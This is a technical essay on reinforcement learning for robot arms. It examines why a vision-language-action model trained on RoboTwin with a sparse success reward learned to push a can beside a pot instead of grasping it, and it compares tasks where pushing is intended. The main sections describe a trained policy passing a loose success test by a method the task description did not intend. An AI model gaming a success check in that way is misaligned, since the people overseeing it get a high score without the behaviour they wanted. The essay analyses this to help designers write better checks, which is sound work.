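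Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task. Each copy first learned to imitate 1,000 demonstrations, then practised on 1,000 scenes that varied in clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of the instruction. A successful attempt earned a reward of 1, and any other attempt earned 0. Every action in a successful attempt got the same credit, even if it contributed nothing.

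Under the sparse reward in the Fetch tasks, a faster method earns more. Here, a success earns 1 whether it takes 60 steps or 190, so if speed favoured pushing in RoboTwin, it did so less directly.

### Eight attempts at the same scene

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from work on language models. The model attempts each scene eight times. The attempts differ because the model draws its actions at random from the probabilities it has assigned to them. The algorithm then gives each attempt a score called the advantage:

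advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and actions from attempts with a negative advantage less likely. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage depends only on how many of the eight attempts succeed.

| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
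|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

A push and a grasp that succeed in the same group get the same advantage. Pushing can still take over if it succeeds more often. Suppose one attempt in eight is a push, and pushes succeed 60% of the time and grasps 28%. The overall success rate is then 32%. Over many groups, a push gets an average advantage of about +0.60 and a grasp about −0.09. Pushes become more common, although every successful grasp still earns the full reward. (The 28% is the can model's success rate after imitation. The other numbers are illustrative.)

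A successful push gets a larger advantage in scenes where the model grasps badly, and the largest possible advantage when seven grasps fail and one push works. In a scene where grasping works seven times in eight, a successful push gets only 0.38, and a failed push gets −2.65.

The first pushes probably came from failed grasps. The demonstrations teach the model to move the gripper to the can and then towards the pot. If the gripper misses its grasp and the arm keeps moving, it may push the can roughly towards the pot. The model is slow to correct a missed grasp because it commits to 25 movements at a time. Li and colleagues don't trace where the pushes came from, so this is a guess, but it would explain how a model with no demonstrations of pushing was first rewarded for it.

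### How the model could leave the demonstrations behind

Li and colleagues thought the demonstrations were too alike and that models trained on them settled on a narrow set of solutions. They changed the usual algorithm in several ways to widen the search.

They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which made the probabilities of the possible actions more even. An action 1,000 times less likely than the most probable one became only about 75 times less likely.

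Li and colleagues also loosened the clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the policy. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one passes a set limit, the algorithm stops pushing the probability higher. They raised this limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so rare actions that work can become common sooner. If each update multiplied an action's probability by exactly the limit, going from 1% to 50% would take 22 updates at 1.2 and 16 at 1.28.

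The third change, dynamic sampling, discards groups in which all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, since they carry no information about which actions were better. It keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups.

Finally, they removed GRPO's usual penalty for departing from a reference policy, which here would be the model that had just learned to imitate the demonstrations. This saved memory and computing time, and Li and colleagues also argued that the penalty could limit exploration of new behaviours. Without it, nothing in the training objective ties the model to grasping.

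Li and colleagues tested these changes on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer tasks from another simulated benchmark. The first three each raised the success rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. Removing the penalty made little difference to success and shortened training by about 10%. They report no such comparison for the can or A2B tasks, so it isn't clear which changes, if any, the pushes depended on.

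### Whether short successes count for more

The objective published by Li and colleagues divides each attempt's contribution by its length. An attempt's total weight therefore doesn't depend on its length, but each action gets more weight in a shorter attempt. Attempts end once they succeed, so actions in quick successes get more weight than actions in slow ones.

Suppose a successful push takes 100 steps, a successful grasp takes 150, and a failure runs to the 200-step limit. If half of the attempts in a group succeed, the advantage is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Each action then has a weight of 1/100 in a successful push, 1/150 in a successful grasp and −1/200 in a failure.

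The early movement that commits the arm to pushing or grasping matters most. If both methods succeed half of the time, this movement gets an average weight of +0.0025 for the push and about +0.0008 for the grasp. Both averages would be zero if the formula divided every attempt by the same number, so the division favours the shorter method. With these numbers, and while most attempts are still grasps, a push that works 39% of the time does as well as a grasp that works 50% of the time.

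Li and colleagues don't discuss this effect or report how many steps the pushes took. The size of the effect also depends on whether the training code follows the printed formula.

The time limit may also favor pushing over grasping. Li and colleagues stopped attempts after 200, 400 or 800 steps, depending on the task. *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, part of the documentation for another training library, RLinf, lists a limit of 200 steps for placing a cup on a coaster, a task with demonstrations that average 174 steps. If the same limit applies to the can task, an arm that follows the demonstrated pace has only about 50 steps to spare, which leaves little time for a second try if the first grasp misses.

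### Success before and after

Li and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to models already trained on 0, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations, and tested each model on 100 scenes it had not been trained on. The table gives the success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Move can pot | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
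| Place A2B left | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
| Place A2B right | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |

The model without demonstrations started at 0% and stayed there. If no attempt succeeds, every attempt in a group gets the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The model therefore needed the demonstrated grasps even to learn to push. Those grasps brought the arm close enough to success for trial and error to work, much as starting with the object already grasped did for the Fetch arm in 2017.

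A low success rate causes nearly the same difficulty. If all scenes were equally hard, a model that succeeds 28.1% of the time would get mixed results in 93% of its groups, while a model that succeeds 9.4% of the time would get them in 55%. In a task of picking up two bottles, the model with 100 demonstrations started at 1.2%, which would give mixed results in only 9% of groups, and it reached 4.3%.

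The gain on the can task is far too large to be chance. The gains on the A2B tasks after 1,000 demonstrations are less certain, because they are 8 or 9 points and each rate, measured over 100 test scenes, has a standard error of about 5 points. Place A2B left also improved least of the twelve RoboTwin 2.0 tasks in the paper's main comparison, so even if pushing helped the model there, it didn't make the task easy.

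Li and colleagues illustrate the pushes with sequences of images but don't report what share of the successes were pushes, and it can't be worked out from the success rates. If grasping had stayed as reliable and as common as before, pushes would account for 33 of the 61 percentage points on the can task, or slightly over half of the successes. But pushes could account for fewer if reinforcement learning also improved the grasp, or for nearly all of the successes if pushing almost entirely replaced grasping.

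The low starting success rates suggest why a push could compete with a grasp, since even a crude push needn't be very reliable to do better. None of the models that Li and colleagues trained only by imitation succeeded more than 41% of the time on the can task. RoboVerse's *RoboTwin → MetaSim / Sapien integration*, the documentation for a project that brings the benchmark's tasks into another framework, reports a similar result for a different kind of imitation policy, which succeeded in 6 of 20 test episodes.

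The same reward improved lifting in tasks that could not be solved by pushing. The success rate rose from 10.1% to 64.1% for raising a pot with both arms, and from 29.7% to 68.3% for picking up two bottles. So a reward of 1 for success reinforces whatever behaviour passes the success test, whether that is lifting or pushing. Pushing can pass in the can and A2B tasks because the object can reach its target by sliding.

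RLinf has since trained OpenVLA-OFT on the can task with GRPO too. Its newer documentation reports an increase in success rate from 9.37% to 83.59%, well above the result of Li and colleagues, but does not mention whether the arm pushes or grasps. Anyone could count the pushes without training a new model, because RLinf links to the trained models and its software can save videos of the test episodes.

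### What the instruction asks for

The earlier edition of RLinf's documentation describes the can task as using one arm to "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot". Pushing the can meets only the second half of that description. The newer edition's description is "Move a can to beside the pot", which a push satisfies. In the earlier edition's A2B tasks, the arm only has to "place" one object to the left or right of the other. "Place" suggests that the object has been picked up, but doesn't require it as clearly as "pick up" does.

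Baidu's quick-start guide, *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, reproduces longer task descriptions from RoboTwin. In the can task, the arm has to grasp the can, move it upward and place it near the pot. The A2B descriptions also begin with a grasp, and they suggest shifting the target position by 0.13, presumably 13 cm, to the left or right of the second object. But several of the descriptions name functions in the simulator's code, so they seem meant for whoever writes the program that produces the demonstrations. That makes them good evidence of how RoboTwin's designers expected the robot to do the task, but weaker evidence of what the trained model was asked to do.

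Li and colleagues say that the wording of the instructions varied, but don't print the instructions for these tasks. Pushing the can conflicts with part of the instruction if the model received "pick up the can", but not if it received "move the can".

The instruction's wording probably made little difference to the training. Each copy of the model practised a single task, and the reward didn't depend on the words. A model that only practises putting a can beside a pot can succeed without using the instruction, and nothing in the training made it treat "pick up" differently from "push". Its pushes and successes therefore don't show whether it understood the instruction.

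A fairer test of instruction-following would be to train one model on both "push the can to the pot" and "pick up the can and put it beside the pot", and to count an attempt as a success only if the model used the instructed method. The model would then have to use the instruction to tell which movement earns the reward.

### What the simulator checks

Every RoboTwin task has its own success test, `check_success()`. According to RoboVerse, the simulator runs this test during the attempt and ends the attempt early if it succeeds. Li and colleagues don't list the test conditions for the can and A2B tasks. But they write that grasping and pushing receive equal rewards once the task is complete, so an object pushed into place must pass the tests.

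D-Robotics' *block handover* contains the success test for a different task, apparently from an earlier version of RoboTwin. In that task, the left arm passes a block to the right arm, which puts it on a target. The test requires three things:

- The block is within 2 cm of the target in each horizontal direction.
- Its height is within 1.5 mm of a fixed value.
- The right gripper is open.

The function does not check for a handover, so an attempt would still count if the right arm could get the block onto the target alone.

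Requiring an open gripper presumably ensures that the arm has let go of the block. If the can task has the same condition, pushing has a small advantage, because an arm that pushes with its fingers open already meets the condition, while an arm that grasps the can has to release it first.

The `check_success()` code for `move_can_pot` and the two A2B tasks determines exactly how much freedom the model had. The size of the area that counts as "beside the pot" matters because a push is less precise than a placement and benefits more from a large target. It also matters whether the can must be upright and at rest. If not, an attempt could end as a success while the can is still sliding or after it has fallen over. RLinf's main training measure, `success_once`, would also count a can that passed the test for a moment and then slid on.

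### A discovery or a missed instruction

Li and colleagues regard the push as a discovery. In their view, reinforcement learning can find new patterns, while imitation only reproduces those in the demonstrations. They credit the simple reward, which doesn't specify how to do the task and so leaves the model free to explore. They compare the push with the "Aha Moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that began to re-examine its own reasoning while being trained with rewards for correct answers. They also call pushing the can more efficient than grasping it.

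Pushing the can is probably more efficient, since the arm doesn't have to close its fingers, lift the can or let go. But Li and colleagues don't report how much time, distance or energy each method takes, or how often each succeeds. The small gains on the A2B tasks are a reason to ask for these numbers.

The push was absent from the demonstrations. The abstract makes a broader claim, describing patterns beyond those seen in the "previous training process". That process includes OpenVLA's original training on a large, mixed collection of robot recordings, some of which may well show robots pushing things. The model never succeeded without demonstrations of the task, so it could not already push a can to a pot, but it could still have had some general knowledge of pushing that reinforcement learning brought out.

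A critic of this view would conclude that the reward left out part of the task, because the task description mentions picking up the can and the demonstrations all show it, but the trained model doesn't do it. The critic and Li and colleagues would both say that the model pushes because a push earns as much as a grasp, but they disagree about whether it should earn as much.

The thousand demonstrations are weaker evidence that the designers wanted a grasp than they seem. A program produced them, and the instructions for writing that program are built around functions for grasping and placing objects, so it would produce grasps whether or not anyone cared about the method. The demonstrations would be much better evidence of what people want if human operators had been free to push the can and had picked it up a thousand times.

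The purpose of the task matters more. Pushing is enough for someone who only wants the can beside the pot, but someone teaching the robot to pick up cans, perhaps so that it can later put one in the pot, has a model that scores 61% and may have become worse at grasping. Li and colleagues don't report whether the pushing model can still pick up the can on request.

Their experiments on LIBERO offer some reassurance. They trained models by reinforcement learning on nine tasks and tested them on a tenth. In one test, this raised the success rate for picking up a bottle of salad dressing and putting it in a basket by 36.5 points, while further imitation training on the same nine tasks made the model fail. Training on outcomes can therefore strengthen a grasp and carry it over to a new object. But a basket has sides, so those tasks gave the models little opportunity to push, whereas the can task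 let the model stop grasping without losing any reward.

The success rates also don't measure side effects. The practice scenes contained clutter, and an arm that slides a can across a crowded table may shove other objects out of the way. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If the test checks only the can, the pot and the grippers, a push that displaces other objects earns the same reward as one that doesn't.

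The physical experiments also don't show whether the push is useful. Li and colleagues trained only in simulation, then tested four tasks on a pair of real arms, with 50 trials per task. The text lists the tasks as stacking bowls, handing over a block, picking up a bottle and clicking a bell, but the results table has placing an empty cup instead of the handover. Neither list includes the can or A2B tasks. Average success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, so reinforcement learning in simulation did carry over to real arms, but a push learned in simulation might not, because a real can may slide or tip differently from a simulated one.

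### Getting the model to keep its grasp

A designer who wants the can picked up could keep the reward at 0 or 1 and tighten the success test. An attempt would count only if the can ended up beside the pot and the gripper had at some point held it clear of the table. ManiSkill and Isaac Lab use a similar condition to decide when an arm earns credit for transport, but here it would apply only once, to the whole attempt.

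Requiring a grasp makes learning much harder for an untrained arm, but it should hinder this model much less. If most of the model's successes after imitation were grasps, its success rate would still start close to 28%, and the great majority of its groups would still contain both successes and failures. The model has already learned the hardest part of grasping from the demonstrations, so a designer who has them can reasonably require a grasp.

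Bringing back the penalty for departing from the original policy is a less certain remedy. For a plain reward with a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each method's original frequency by exp(success rate / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model pushes in 1% of attempts, and pushes again succeed 60% of the time and grasps 28%. The best policy then pushes in about 20% of attempts with β = 0.1 and about 97% with β = 0.04. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the exact values would differ, but a light penalty may only delay the switch to pushing. A heavy penalty would also hold back improvements to the grasp, because it applies equally to useful and unwanted departures from the demonstrations.

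Continuing to imitate demonstrations during reinforcement learning, as Shi and colleagues did, has a similar effect. Their demonstrations showed grasps, so the imitation may also have discouraged pushing. It has the same weakness as the penalty, because the policy can still earn a reward by pushing, and that reward may outweigh the incentive to imitate.

Li and colleagues report no run of the can task that required lifting. Such a run would take fairly little compute, 12 to 24 hours on eight GPUs, and would help to show how much pushing contributed. If the model still reached about 61%, that would mean it didn't need to push. A much lower result would mean that pushing had been making up for a grasp the model never learned to do reliably.

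## Tasks where pushing is the intended skill, and what pushing cannot do

Pushing the can in RoboTwin looks like a shortcut because the robot had been shown how to grasp it. In other tasks, the designers want the arm to push. Two of the best-known examples, FetchPush and FetchSlide, were released with FetchPickAndPlace and use the same sparse and dense rewards.

### The same reward with locked fingers

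In FetchPush, the arm has to move a block to a target on the table. According to Farama's *Push*, the documentation for the task, the simulator keeps the gripper closed, so the part of the action that would normally open and close the fingers has no effect. Every target is at the block's resting height. (One sentence in the documentation allows for targets in mid-air, but the fixed height rules them out.)

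FetchSlide has a puck on a long, slippery table. According to Farama's *Slide*, the target is outside the robot's workspace, so the arm has to hit the puck hard enough for it to slide there and stop.

| Task | Fingers | Surface | Targets | What full success takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPush | Locked | Ordinary table | On the table, within reach | Pushing or rolling |
| FetchSlide | Locked | Slippery table | On the table, out of reach | Hitting |
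| FetchPickAndPlace | Free | Ordinary table | On the table and in the air | Grasping, at least for high targets |

All three tasks use the same reward, so the gripper, the surface and the targets determine which skill the arm learns. An arm that pushes perfectly and never lifts would succeed in every FetchPush episode but only about 56% of FetchPickAndPlace episodes.

Locking the fingers prevents a grasp but doesn't guarantee a clean push. Plappert and colleagues report that the arm usually learns a mixture of pushing and rolling. Rolling is rewarded as much as pushing because the reward doesn't depend on the block's orientation.

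A designer can also forbid lifting by rule, just as a pick-and-place task can require it. In the push task in Dexsuite, another collection of simulated tasks, an episode fails if the cube rises above a small threshold.

FetchSlide is harder to learn than FetchPush because the arm cannot correct the puck's path after the hit. In the 2017 version, Andrychowicz and colleagues accepted any puck that stopped within 20 cm of the target. Even so, HER solved the task almost perfectly only when it took replay goals from later in the same episode. The public version reduces the tolerance to 5 cm, which makes the target area one-sixteenth as large. Plappert and colleagues trained their arms on it for four times as many epochs as on FetchPush.

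The 2017 version drew its targets from a 60 cm square centred 40 cm from the gripper's starting position, so the nearest were only about 10 cm from that position. The arm may have been able to push the puck to some of these without letting it slide freely.

### Objects too wide or too heavy to hold

To pick up an object, a gripper must open wide enough to fit around it, and the arm must carry its full weight. When a robot pushes an object along a level floor, the floor carries the weight and the robot only has to overcome friction. The force needed is roughly

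F = μmg,

where m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, which describes how strongly the two surfaces resist sliding. With μ = 0.5, pushing a 17 kg box takes about 83 newtons, half as much as lifting it.

In *VOFA* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot pushed a loaded cardboard box that weighed more than half as much as the robot. The box was about a metre wide and 70 cm high. The robot had trained only in simulation, with boxes of 1 to 8 kg and friction coefficients from 0.1 to 1.0.

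The reward included a term for the distance between the box and its target, regardless of how the robot moved the box. Other terms rewarded the robot for reaching the box with both hands, keeping it in view and standing on the side opposite the target. A penalty discouraged tilting the box.

The policy that relied on the robot's camera succeeded in 91% of simulated attempts overall. With boxes of 8 to 12 kg, heavier than any in training, its success rate fell to 69%. On the physical robot it succeeded in over 80% of trials, although the team ran only five trials for each weight.

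The reward term for standing on the correct side of the box was critical. Without it, the robot tended to touch the box too early, from a side where it couldn't push towards the target. A reward based only on the box's position would give no credit for walking around the box first.

### Pushing to make a grasp possible

In a crowded bin or on a crowded table, a robot may need to push before it can grasp. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Push-Grasp Policy Learning Using Equivariant Models and Grasp Score Optimization*, trained one neural network to propose grasps, a second to score them and a third to choose pushes of 10 cm. During training, the program tried a simulated grasp after each push. The push earned a reward of 1 if the grasp succeeded, and otherwise earned the change in the predicted grasp score. Pushes were therefore rewarded for making the object easier to grasp, regardless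 of where it ended up.

Pushing helps only if the robot chooses useful pushes and can then grasp well. In simulated scenes with 25 objects, the robot cleared 35.5% of them without pushing and 87.8% when it could push up to five times before a grasp. With 10 objects, pushing raised the share from 69.2% to 93.9%. An older method tested for comparison gained almost nothing from pushing in the 25-object scenes, rising from 13.8% to 14.6%.

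On a physical robot, the new method grasped 86 of 100 chosen objects, compared with 51 for the best older method. Much of that lead probably came from better grasping. In simulation with 25 objects, replacing the new push network with the older one lowered the grasp success rate from 92% to 82%, while replacing the grasp network lowered it to about 50%.

An earlier study, Zhou and Held's *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), used pushing to grasp a single box lying flat in a bin. The box is too wide to grasp from above, and if the gripper approaches from the side, the table blocks its lower finger. The arm learned to push the box against the bin's wall with its upper finger, tilt it up and let it drop onto the lower finger. The reward depended on how close the gripper was to the desired grasp, with a penalty while the table blocked that grasp, but it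 had no term for using the wall.

In simulation, the arm learned to do this every time. When Zhou and Held removed the walls, the arm pushed the object off the table and the success rate was zero.

When the wall is tall, the gripper may not fit around the box even after the arm has stood it up. *Leveraging Extrinsic Dexterity for Occluded Grasping on Grasp Constraining Walls* (Kobashi and Tomizuka, 2025) has the arm tilt the box up, push it sideways to where the gripper fits, and then grasp it. In simulation with tall walls, Zhou and Held's method never succeeded, while this one succeeded in all 30 attempts. It also succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts with six objects on a physical robot, though the wall was lower because a tall one would have blocked the camera.

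More recent work combines pushing and grasping more closely. In *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026), the arm pushes, slides or turns an object, with no preset target position, until it can be grasped. *Uni-PNP* (2026) describes a single policy that pushes, tips and grasps objects to bring them to a given position and orientation. The policy spends most of its time acquiring and controlling grasps, so pushing complements grasping more than it replaces it.

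### Where a pushed object can go

A steady push can't lift an object off its surface or move it across a wide gap or over a wall. If the object falls off the edge, the arm usually can't push it back.

Even on a single surface, the object needs a clear path, and the gripper needs room behind the object whenever the push changes direction. An object in a corner has to be pulled or lifted out. *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) handles these constraints by first finding a path for the object and then checking whether the arm can carry out the next several pushes. The paper tests the method in simulation on 22 objects in six scenes.

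A pushed object can also topple. Suppose the arm slowly pushes an evenly loaded box of width w, measured along the direction of the push, at a height z above the table. The box tips instead of sliding if

z > w / (2μ).

With μ = 0.5, the arm can slide a box without tipping it only if it pushes at a height no greater than the box's width. A bottle 7 cm wide and 30 cm tall must be pushed within its lowest 7 cm, while the 5 cm Fetch block can be pushed anywhere up to its top edge. With more friction, a push near the top would tip the block over, which may be how the Fetch arm learned to roll it.

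In physical tests, *Learning Geometry-Aware Nonprehensile Pushing and Pulling with Dexterous Hands* (2025) found that tall objects such as a lamp and a spray bottle often toppled. With flat objects, the hand risked hitting the table as it approached.

Finally, a push can turn an object. When Hu, Xu and colleagues attached weights to one side of the box, it rotated and left its intended path. The robot detected this, walked to a better position and continued. In *Poke and Strike* (2025), a robot explored an object to estimate its centre of mass, then pushed it. The robot succeeded in all five trials when the centre of mass was shifted to the left, but in only three of five when it was shifted to the right.

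A firm grasp avoids much of this, because the object moves and turns with the gripper.

### Friction that the simulator gets wrong

Friction matters most when the arm hits an object and lets it slide. An object that leaves the gripper at speed v travels a distance of

d = v² / (2μg).

*Poke and Strike* estimated friction coefficients of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.15 for pucks with different undersides. A hit that sends the 0.12 puck 60 cm would send the 0.09 puck 80 cm and the 0.15 puck 48 cm. If the target were 60 cm away, the other two pucks would miss it by more than FetchSlide's tolerance.

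A slow push is more forgiving because an object moving at 20 cm per second slides only about 1 cm after the gripper stops, even with μ = 0.2, and the arm can track the object and correct its course. Friction still affects the force needed and how the object turns. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) used box pushing to study transfer from simulation to physical robots because the task is very sensitive to mass and friction. During training, it varied the friction coefficient between box and table from 0.2 to 0.8, so the force needed varied fourfold. Weight distribution matters too. In *Phys2Real* (2025), moving a weight from one end of a T-shaped block to the other changed how the block responded to pushes.

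The simulator may also represent contact poorly. The simulation in *Poke and Strike* treats the contact between puck and table as a single point, whereas a real puck touches the table with its whole underside. Zhou and Held noticed that MuJoCo sometimes produced unrealistic contacts with its default settings. They shortened the simulation's time step from 2 milliseconds to 1 and changed a setting to reduce slipping. The Fetch tasks use the 2-millisecond step.

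Varying the physics during training helps. When Zhou and Held varied the object's size, density and friction, as well as the arm's controller settings, the policy succeeded in 78% of attempts on a physical robot, compared with 33% for a policy trained under only one set of conditions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of friction.

Pushing can still succeed much less often on real robots than in simulation. In *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026), a mobile robot pushed furniture, including a load beyond its arm's rated capacity at full extension. Its success rate was 94.1% in simulation but 72.9% and 57.1% with two real pieces of furniture. Errors in sensing or control could explain part of that drop.

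Grasping depends on friction too, but mainly between the fingers and the object. The gripper can often compensate for low friction by squeezing harder, and friction with the table no longer matters once the object is in the air.

### Does the user need more than the final position?

A designer can decide whether a push fulfils a task by asking whether the user would accept the result knowing that the robot never lifted the object. If not, the reason usually suggests something the success test should measure.

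| What the user needs | Is a push enough? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The object at a place on the same surface | Yes, if the path is clear | Final position, and whether the object has stopped |
| The object on a shelf or behind a barrier | No | Final height or compartment |
| The object upright or facing a certain way | Sometimes | Final orientation and greatest tilt along the way |
| Other objects left where they were | Only with enough clearance | How far the other objects moved |
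| No spills, scratches or hard knocks | Sometimes | Tilt, speed, contact force and sliding distance |
| A robot that can pick the object up | No | A stable grasp and a lift |

A position-only reward scores moving an empty cardboard box 50 cm across a table the same way as moving a full glass of water that distance. Pushing the box is probably fine. Pushing the glass might be fine too, if the arm pushes slowly near the base, but a quick shove could spill the water and still earn full reward.

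Requiring a grasp wouldn't fully solve the problem with the glass, because a gripper can squeeze too hard or tilt the glass while carrying it. A better approach would be to limit tilt, acceleration and force directly, and let the arm use any method within those limits. Hu, Xu and colleagues did part of this by penalizing tilt while leaving the robot free to push.

Requiring a grasp makes sense when the user needs the robot to grasp the object, for example because the robot will later have to lift RoboTwin's can into the pot.
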